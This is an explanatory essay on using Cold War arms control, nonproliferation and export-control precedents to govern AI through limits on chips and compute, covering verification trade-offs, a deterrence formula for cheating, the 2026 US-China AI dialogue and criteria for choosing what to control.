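# Arms control as a model for governing AI through the states that control chips and compute

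## What arms control is and what advanced AI is built from

Arms control is the practice of states agreeing to limit how they make, hold, test or use certain weapons. The best-known examples come from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated caps on their nuclear arsenals and worked together to stop other countries from building their own. None of these agreements included every state, but they could still work because only a few governments had the weapons or the materials to make them.

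Advanced artificial intelligence depends on specialised chips, which are comparably scarce. Developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of them to build the most capable AI models, and companies in a handful of countries dominate their production. Some researchers therefore propose that the states that control the chips should limit dangerous AI, much as the nuclear powers limited warheads and kept bomb materials from spreading.

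### Three kinds of regime

The term "arms control" often covers policies with quite different aims, as Daase and Kuhn note in *The Foundations of Arms Control*, a course text last revised in December 2025. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* defines it broadly, including treaties against the spread of a technology, bans, limits on numbers and rules for wartime use. For AI, it helps to distinguish three arrangements, because they differ in who has promised what to whom.

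Arms control in the narrow sense is a bargain in which rivals each accept a limit on themselves. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired in February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that this left the two largest arsenals without a binding cap for the first time in more than fifty years.

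Nonproliferation aims to keep a weapon from spreading to states that lack it. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has 191 members. Five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons but promise eventual disarmament, while the other members give up the option of acquiring them but keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these other members do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and Daase and Kuhn give the NPT much of the credit. Kennedy's warning can't show how much of the restraint the treaty caused, but few people at the time expected an outcome this good. Daase and Kuhn also note that any such deal creates a lasting grievance, because some states may have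 what others may not.

An export control is a state's own rule about what its companies may sell abroad. States that make the same sensitive good may form a supplier group to coordinate their rules. Neither step requires the agreement of the buyer's government. Through CoCom, a Cold War committee, the United States and its allies withheld advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for today's controls on China, concludes that the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies.

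The difference matters most for verification. A state that signs a treaty can promise to declare what it holds and let inspectors in, but a state subject to export controls has made no such promise, so the seller has to find out alone where the goods went. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) applies this to the US restrictions on AI chips that began in October 2022. Those restrictions depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, catch shipments that pass through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting the same computing power over the internet, but they provide no means of doing any of this.

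### How AI proposals mix them

Writers on AI borrow from all three kinds of regime, often without distinguishing them. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls the American chip restrictions the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" and proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would build on them. Member states would adopt safety and security rules, track their advanced chips, and sell such chips in quantity only to states that an international AI agency had found compliant. A state found non-compliant could buy again once it came back into compliance. Belfield thinks the agency would most likely start as a group of US allies, without China.

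Members of this scheme accept a limit on themselves and deny access to everyone else. The NPT is similar in that it bars its parties from exporting nuclear material and processing equipment to states outside IAEA safeguards. But the states without nuclear weapons that joined the NPT consented to inspection, whereas China, in the version Belfield expects, would have consented to nothing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also uses the NPT as a comparison, for an arrangement in which members share norms for safe development and together restrict the spread of AI capabilities to non-members. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, draws lessons from both the NPT and US-Russian treaties, grouping them together as nuclear arms control.

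People confuse export controls with arms control agreements partly because export controls are the usual tool of nonproliferation, as the EUNPDC eLearning course (the European Union's training programme on the subject) explains. A hybrid of the two may well be the right design for AI. But the NPT's record is weak evidence that denying exports would restrain a rival that never signed an agreement, and we can learn little from New START's inspections about a country that is involved only because others refuse to sell to it.

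### How developers make and run a model

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple processing units linked by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and together they make up the trained model. People can copy the weights like any other file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers arrive at those numbers. They first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In the main training run, or pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months. The chips used for training are built to do very many calculations at once. They sit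 together in a data centre with fast links between them because they have to exchange results constantly while training a single model. A large site also needs its own heavy supply of power and cooling.

Pre-training yields a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine it with narrower sets of examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They also add software around the model, such as filters and tools for browsing the web, and either release the model to users or keep it for their own use.

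Running a finished model is called inference. A single answer takes far less computing than the training run did, but a popular service answers millions of people, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) reports that inference already used most of the world's AI computing power by 2024. Inference has since become a source of capability too. Reasoning systems work through intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they have more computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and extra computation during inference, and less to making models bigger. A rule that covered only pre-training would therefore miss a growing part of what makes a model powerful.

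### FLOP and H100-equivalents

Researchers call the computing power used to train or run models "compute", and they measure it in two ways that are easy to mix up. They measure the total used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. They measure the speed of a chip or data centre in FLOP per second.

A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at a full theoretical speed of 10²⁰ operations per second would take a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

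Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates this by dividing a chip's peak operations per second, at a given numerical precision, by the H100's. A chip half as fast counts as half an H100. The conversion leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which matter in a large training run, so two stocks with the same total in H100-equivalents may not be equally useful.

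The research group Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates of computing capacity in H100-equivalents. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* used earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage to estimate the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. This data centre has only 7% of the capacity of the largest site in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which must therefore hold well over a million H100-equivalents. These figures go out of date quickly because the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

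### Why compute became the usual candidate for control

An AI model needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, and a government could in principle try to regulate any of them. Sastry and colleagues make the standard case for regulating compute, which rests on four properties. Large clusters are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw a great deal of power. Chips are excludable because whoever holds them can keep others from using them, whereas anyone who has downloaded a published algorithm can use it. Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, which nobody can do for talent. The supply chain is concentrated, with several key steps that depend on very few firms. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still starts its discussion of hardware from these four properties. Even Lamberth and Scharre, who doubt that states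 could contain a technology as diffuse as AI, list restrictions on computing hardware among the possible ways to verify an agreement.

Ownership is concentrated as well. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But the owner and the user are often different companies. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their capacity from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. A government could therefore reach a leading developer through its cloud provider, but it would also have to deal with the provider's many other customers. Epoch AI judged in 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to the top developers.

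Participants in this debate agree that compute is only an indirect measure of danger. Sastry and colleagues call it a high-level proxy for what a model can do, and they warn that better algorithms can get the same result with less of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds two developments that further weaken the link between compute and danger: distillation, in which developers train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, and training spread over several sites, which reduces the need for one huge data centre. Distillation helps followers more than leaders because it needs a stronger model to copy from. Compute is therefore a better means of controlling who reaches the frontier first than who gets there a year or two later.

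### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) systematically reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Hatz ran keyword searches in two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that engaged little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued only for extending existing agreements or law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

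The review's criteria favour people who find nuclear history useful. They would have excluded a critic who dismissed the comparison in a few pages and recommended nothing. The review therefore shows well how researchers use the analogy, but it is poor evidence of how many accept it.

Hatz sorts the 43 works into four problem areas:

- **Early development of a transformative technology.** These works go back to the 1930s and 1940s, including the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to keep fission research secret and the failed Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of dangerous nuclear activities.
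- **International security and strategy.** Here authors adapt ideas such as deterrence. In one proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals could attack its AI infrastructure.
- **International institutions and agreements.** Many authors consider an IAEA for AI, and most of them also stress how badly the model fits software that changes quickly and spreads easily. Difficulties with verification push several of them towards controlling chips.
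- **Domestic safety regulation.** The precedent is the nuclear power plant rather than the bomb, and the lessons concern regulators, liability and the reporting of accidents.

Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful even where it offers no template. Researchers can take from it a developed vocabulary for strategic competition, and can learn which arrangements failed or would fail for AI because the technologies differ. It also makes ambitious proposals respectable, since serious people once proposed international control of atomic energy. This is a persuasive defence of the analogy as an aid to thinking, but it sets a low standard, because a comparison can break down completely and still teach something. It is harder to show that the states that control chips could run a working regime, and the fact that statesmen once took a bold plan seriously is little evidence that they could, particularly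 since that plan failed.

Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, gives a different reason not to abandon the comparison too early. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology lay, in response to critics who often say that this line is clear and that AI has no equivalent. Röhrlich adds that states settled for the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most foolproof. Researchers continue to use the analogy regardless. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes nuclear arms control as its main frame, while openly putting clarity ahead of precision in the comparison.

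### Where things stand

As of December 2026, no agreement between states limits AI compute. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That understanding does not limit chips, data centres or training runs, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work.

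## Judging what rival states would accept

No treaty can restrain a great power that sees no advantage in it. The first question about any proposed limit on AI is therefore whether the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would both prefer holding back together to racing. Each would also have to believe that the other was holding back. Inspectors can help by counting chips and visiting data centres, but their evidence won't change the mind of a government that wants to race.

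### Why inspection can sink an agreement

Rivals sometimes fail to agree on arms control even when they share an interest in restraint. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspection is why such agreements are so rare, according to Daley's summary in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy magazine. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement needs a level of access that satisfies one side without endangering the other, and often there isn't one. The problem is worst where satellites and other remote tools are not enough and inspectors have to enter sites that mix permitted and forbidden work.

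In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The negotiators needed inspections because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but every visit was also an opportunity to spy. Daley points out that each number reflected a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than a technical calculation. The two countries also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording, so the number of inspections was not the only obstacle to a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the one category that required inspectors on the ground, and both countries continued those tests for decades.

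A large AI data centre poses the same difficulty. Satellites can detect it, but one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To confirm that a training run stayed below some limit, an inspector might ask for chip inventories, records of use, network traffic and details of the training. Daley notes that the inspector could also learn from this information how fast the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

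AI tools that help a monitor spot a forbidden run also help it learn other things from the same data, such as the timing of a laboratory's experiments. The inspected state has to worry about what a rival with better tools could infer years later from records handed over today. Engineers are working on ways to confirm compliance without disclosing anything else, though Daley considers it conjecture whether these would work against a determined state.

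### When cheating pays

How much inspection is enough depends on what a cheater could win. Suppose a state has signed a limit and is considering a secret violation. If nobody detects the violation in time, the state gains G compared with complying. If the other side does detect it in time, the state loses L, which covers any penalties and the loss of an agreement that it valued. With p as the probability of timely detection, the expected value of cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. Cheating does not pay when this is negative, which means when

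p > G/(G + L).

If the gain G equals the loss L, inspectors need a better than 0.5 chance of catching the violation in time. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need more than 0.9, and if it is ninety-nine times the loss, more than 0.99. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 means missing one violation in a hundred instead of one in ten. If Coe and Vaynman are right, much of that improvement would require states to give inspectors access to their secrets.

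A lead in AI could be decisive, allowing a state that got far enough ahead to stay ahead and dictate terms to everyone else. The gain from cheating would then far exceed any penalty a rival could credibly threaten, and the chance of detection would have to approach certainty, which no inspection system can guarantee. The loss from being caught might also shrink, since a state close to such a lead has little to fear from sanctions that take years to hurt.

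But a government considering a violation does not know what a lead would be worth, and doubt about whether AI will be decisive makes an agreement easier to enforce. If the government sees one chance in ten that the lead would bring 99L, and otherwise expects a gain of only L, its expected gain is 10.8L. The probability of detection needed to deter it then falls from 0.99 to about 0.92.

The word "timely" also matters. If inspectors have a 20% chance each month of noticing a secret training run, independently of earlier months, they have about a 93% chance of catching a run that lasts a year. Their chance of catching a three-month run is about 49%, which is not enough even when the gain and the loss are equal.

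The formula is crude. Nobody can measure G or L, and a potential cheater acts on its own estimate of p, which may be wildly optimistic. The formula treats a government as a single calculating actor that is indifferent to risk. It leaves out false alarms, although a system sensitive enough to catch nearly every violation will also flag innocent states, and enough false accusations could wreck an agreement. It also leaves out fear, which may lead a state to cheat because it suspects that the other side already has. And because the calculation starts after states have signed, it can't be used to predict whether they would sign. The formula is more useful for comparing possible agreements than for predicting what a government will do.

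### From a hotline to a halt

Some bargains need far less inspection than others. Five have come up in discussions of AI, listed here from the weakest to the strongest.

| Bargain | What each side would do | What the other side would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Warn the other about serious AI incidents | Nothing in advance |
| Exchange of test methods | Explain how it tests advanced models | Very little, since it can try the methods itself |
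| Notice of large training runs | Declare runs above a compute threshold before they start | That no large run goes undeclared |
| Cap | Keep training below an agreed limit | That declared runs stay under the limit and no others exist |
| Halt | Stop training more capable models | That chips still serving users are not also training |

Stronger agreements require each side to give up more. They also usually increase the gain from cheating, because it is easier to overtake a rival that has stopped than one that has only agreed to a hotline. But they are not always harder to check. A halt can be easier to check than a cap because any large training run is a violation, so inspectors don't have to measure its size.

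Daley develops reciprocal warning in more detail than any other bargain. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on the chips covered by the agreement. Runs that large would be allowed as long as the state declared them and opened them to monitoring. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that are hard to falsify. A jointly governed secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and request access under agreed restrictions if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

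A state gains less by cheating on this agreement than it would by breaking a cap, since declared runs may go ahead and a violation gains it only secrecy. Daley still thinks the bargain is plausible only if both states expect to go on developing AI and neither believes that a small, temporary lead will become a lasting monopoly. Each must also think it would lose more by scrambling to respond to a surprise than it could gain by hiding its own runs. If a large lead brings a decisive advantage, the state that is behind would welcome warnings, but the state in front would refuse to give them. Some Cold War agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and that each could destroy the other. An AI race that one side expects to win outright might offer no such basis. The most important question is whether any deal would be acceptable to both states, and Daley assumes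 that one would be without trying to show it.

### What weak agreements achieved in the Cold War

Incident channels and exchanges of test methods are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to become more transparent and easier to reach, so that they avoid an unintended war. A separate article in War on the Rocks (2026) reviews the history of these measures with the US-China talks in mind. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the same year that their talks on a full test ban failed. The United States used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 aimed to keep encounters between the two navies from becoming crises.

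Neither measure reduced the number of weapons, but the hotline was the forerunner of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed to set up in 1987. In 2013 they extended the centres' work to crises in cyberspace. In October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn President Putin about interference in the US election.

Mauricio Baker, who has studied nuclear verification for its lessons about AI, found that strong verification systems grew from weaker ones. The first US-Soviet limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, relied on each side's own satellites, and inspectors entered missile sites only after a 1987 treaty. This history is a good reason to begin with something modest, but it doesn't show that modest arrangements tend to grow. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, still has no standing body to verify it. Voluntary measures are also easy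 to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces required under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself and crowd out the security benefits meant to justify it.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the obstacles to the new talks.

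President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to stop "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the strongest models. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry announced a few days later that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments. The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and poultry but does not mention AI.

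The dialogue was first held on 20 September in New York, during trade talks between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions it in one sentence at the end of a report on trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry will continue to handle the follow-up through the same trade mechanism.

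When Xi visited Washington later that week, the two governments' accounts matched on three AI items. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a further exchange in November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists the same three. The fact sheet also says the leaders agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", which does not appear in the Chinese list.

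Neither side has said publicly what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each government would tell the other. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to Chinese state media, later described what the November session might settle in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It called for shared definitions of major risks, and for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. It also wanted the two sides to decide what happens when one of them fails to report. That would be much stronger than a hotline, because reporting would be mandatory instead of voluntary.

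On 10 November Bessent said that the United States expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention model testing or military AI. The understanding that humans should take part in military decisions comes from Bessent's remarks to CNBC after the trip. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. The table above omits it because it covers only military use.

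It is not clear whether the dialogue has met since September. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November, but the Korea Times took the promised November exchange to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen.

So the two governments have agreed in principle to the weakest bargain in the table, and one has said it expects the next weakest. They have not agreed to give notice of training runs, let alone to cap or halt them. The 2026 steps include no verification or enforcement and would not slow either country's AI development, so War on the Rocks declines to call them arms control.

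Even an exchange of test methods would be hard to arrange. Asia Society finds that in both countries, the people who know how to evaluate advanced models are mostly not the people with authority. In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing models, but it can't regulate anyone. The Treasury, which leads the talks, has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy. China has no clearly empowered body for evaluating the risks of frontier models. Asia Society suggests starting with AI that could help people build nuclear, radiological or biological weapons, since neither government wants such abilities to spread. Cyberattacks would be a much more sensitive topic, because each side suspects the other of carrying them out.

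### Objections in Washington and Beijing

Trump has explained why the United States might refuse anything stronger. After the September summit, he told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", put its lead over China at a year or more, and said that a leader does not open up to the other side (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Daley expects the leading state, here the United States, to turn down reciprocal warning. The reasoning is sound if the lead is real, will last, and is worth more than the safety that mutual restraint would provide. The third condition is the most doubtful, because a lead does little to protect a state from accidents with its own systems.

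Trump has not been entirely consistent. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" but also said "we have to watch it", according to VOA. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a report that Trump said both leaders want regulations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier to approve talks. But Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

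David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, argues against an agreement on the grounds that the United States could verify what the Soviet Union did in the Cold War, but with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports the remark, along with his claim that China has already rejected slowing down. This is a serious argument against a halt, because when a decisive lead is at stake, the required probability of detection may be impossible to achieve. It is much weaker against an incident channel, which needs almost no verification. The contrast with the Cold War is also overstated, since in 1963 the United States could not verify a ban on underground tests to its own satisfaction either, and it signed a treaty covering the tests it could detect.

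Chinese officials say they want to talk, preferably in a wider forum. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson offers to continue the bilateral dialogue but describes the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. Beijing resents being asked for restraint while also being contained. In a September essay, Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, called for a slowdown that would include China and for keeping the restrictions on chip sales to it. In response, the foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's remarks a Cold War playbook, the Associated Press reports. Before the Washington summit, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that real discussions could begin only after the United States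 had shown that safety rules bind its own companies.

Some of this is positioning, but the underlying difficulty is real. A cap that held both countries where they are now would lock in China's lag, and one that let China catch up would end the US lead, which Trump refuses to share. Chip restrictions make the problem worse, because a compute limit constrains a country less if it has less compute to begin with. The US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions again in the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. That makes it harder to present a joint limit to Beijing as anything but another restriction.

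On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo builds such tools, so it has an interest in the government's answer. It describes a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia chips that would check work by recomputing it, and a separate test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes both its failures and its successes. These early trials are consistent with Sacks's claim that nobody can verify an agreement today, but they don't support the idea that nobody ever could.

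Researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere have also begun to work on the question together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how governments could turn broad aims into specific claims that the other side can check. The paper appeared on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit. They discuss verification through oversight, technical proofs and computing infrastructure, and say that these mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing, with both officials and companies involved.

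## Choosing what to control: uranium, missiles and chips

Arms control negotiators usually limit objects that inspectors can find and that a dangerous ability depends on, because nobody can count the ability itself, such as a country's ability to destroy a city. The IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium to keep more countries from building nuclear weapons, while Washington and Moscow counted missiles and bombers to cap their existing arsenals. Most proposals for AI would control chips, which have some of the qualities that made uranium and missiles good choices but lack others.

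### What made uranium and missiles controllable

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) explains why the IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium. Obtaining weapons-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while designing and assembling the weapon is comparatively simple. Both metals are also rare and give off radiation, so inspectors can find and identify them with instruments. A government reports how much material it holds and where, and inspectors count, weigh and sample that material. If all the declared material is where the government said it was, none of it has gone into a bomb.

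Nuclear material is hard to control because it also has civilian uses. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium with a higher concentration of uranium-235 than natural uranium, and a bomb needs a much higher concentration still. Operators can rearrange the centrifuges that make reactor fuel to make bomb material instead. Plutonium forms inside ordinary reactors, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the used fuel. Inspectors can tell little about such a plant's purpose from outside, so they have to go in.

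The two superpowers already had plenty of bomb material when they began to limit each other's arsenals, so tracking it would have achieved little. They limited long-range missiles and heavy bombers instead. Satellites could photograph missile silos, which are large and fixed, while a warhead is small enough to fit in a shed. Where missiles were hard to tell apart, negotiators could require changes to their design. The 1991 START treaty required each type to have features that inspectors or satellites could recognise.

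Inspectors could sometimes use an instrument to tell banned weapons from permitted ones. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts developed a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

Counting missiles still measured destructive power only indirectly. Once engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, the count became a less reliable measure of what an arsenal could do. Some later treaties required the two sides to exchange data from test flights, which helped each check how many warheads a new missile could carry. Counting chips has a similar weakness, because better algorithms get more out of each chip.

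These cases suggest five criteria for choosing an item to control. The weapon should be impossible to build without the item, and the item should be hard to make. Inspectors should be able to count it and detect hidden stocks. It should also be separable from civilian uses, so that limiting the weapon does not also restrict civilian activity. Uranium does poorly on the last criterion, but the IAEA's system works anyway, so an item doesn't need to meet all five.

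### Telling a weapon from its civilian relatives

Vaynman has also studied civilian use with another political scientist, Tristan Volpe. They think calling a technology "dual-use" explains little, because almost every weapon has related civilian technology. They focus instead on two narrower properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors will learn while they are looking.

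A technology with only one of these problems leaves room for an agreement. Ships are widely used in trade and war, but battleships are easy to tell from freighters, so the naval powers of 1922 could limit tonnage without inspections. It is hard to tell from outside whether a nuclear plant has a military use, but nuclear plants are separate from most other industry and military activity, so governments could let inspectors in without exposing much else. When a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely integrated, an agreement needs intrusive inspections that would expose too much for either side to accept.

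Technologies can move from one category to another. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles. The Soviet space programme shared boosters and launch sites with the missile force, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from a few well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the first limits on long-range missiles followed. Vaynman and Volpe credit this change in the rockets more than better satellite cameras.

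Spacecraft, by contrast, were hard to control. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1980s armies and businesses both relied on satellites. Three rounds of talks about banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

War on the Rocks uses Vaynman and Volpe's work to contrast missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is big, fixed and plainly military. A fermenter, the tank in which manufacturers grow microbes, may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain many trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

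### The failure of the Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no verification measures (*The Covid19 pandemic in the nexus of biological weapons control*). A limit on quantities would not have helped much, because anyone with a small seed culture can grow more.

The Soviet Union signed the convention while it was starting a massive expansion of its weapons programme, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, an American policy group. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a civilian company that made drugs and vaccines. The federation estimates that Biopreparat had about forty research and production sites, and that its staff was split about evenly between developing new weapons and working on cures and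 antidotes. Estimates of the whole programme's workforce reach about 40,000.

Chas (2022) dates the discovery of the programme's full extent to the 1990s, after two insiders had defected. By then the convention had been in force for more than fifteen years. *Nuclear blindness* reports that even after the discovery, Western experts could not visit the part of the programme that the Ministry of Defence ran.

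Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, shows that a large project can be hard to find. Its buildings were visible, but they looked like the civilian facilities they were said to be, and nobody had a right to inspect them. A forbidden training run in a commercial data centre would have the same kind of cover.

But the convention is weak evidence about inspection, because nobody has tried inspection under it. A draft protocol would have added inspections, but the United States withdrew its support in 2001. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* reports that the United States objected partly because it thought the protocol would create a false belief that an international body could verify the ban. Developing countries complained that the protocol's export controls discriminated against them. War on the Rocks also cites disputes over commercial confidentiality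 and defensive research, and concludes that the technology made the politics harder but was not the only cause of failure.

Industry uses chemicals widely, yet states agreed to inspections in the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, with limits to protect companies' secrets. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the small, specialised role of chemical weapons in the armed forces, which meant inspectors would learn little about other military matters. AI chips don't have such a limited role, so inspecting them could reveal more.

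### Testing the ingredients of AI

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rates computing hardware, data, algorithms, skilled people and trained models as high, medium or low on several properties. The table below uses the paper's ratings for how easily each can be counted and detected, and applies the same tests to chip-making machines and electricity. The other columns are judgments, and a few are debatable. The first row shows bomb material for comparison.

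| Item | Needed? | Hard to make? | Countable? | Detectable? | Separable from ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-usable uranium and plutonium | For every bomb | Yes | High | High | Partly |
| AI chips | In quantity for training, much less to run copied weights | Yes | High | High in big clusters, low in transit | No |
| Chip-making machines | For new chips only | Yes, extremely | High | High in known factories | No |
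| Electricity | Yes | No | High | High at big sites | No |
| Data | Yes | Varies | Medium | Low | No |
| Algorithms | Yes | Hard to invent, easy to copy | Medium | Low | No |
| Skilled people | Yes | Slow to train | Low | Medium | No |
| Model weights | To run the model | Costly to train, easy to copy | Low | Low | No |

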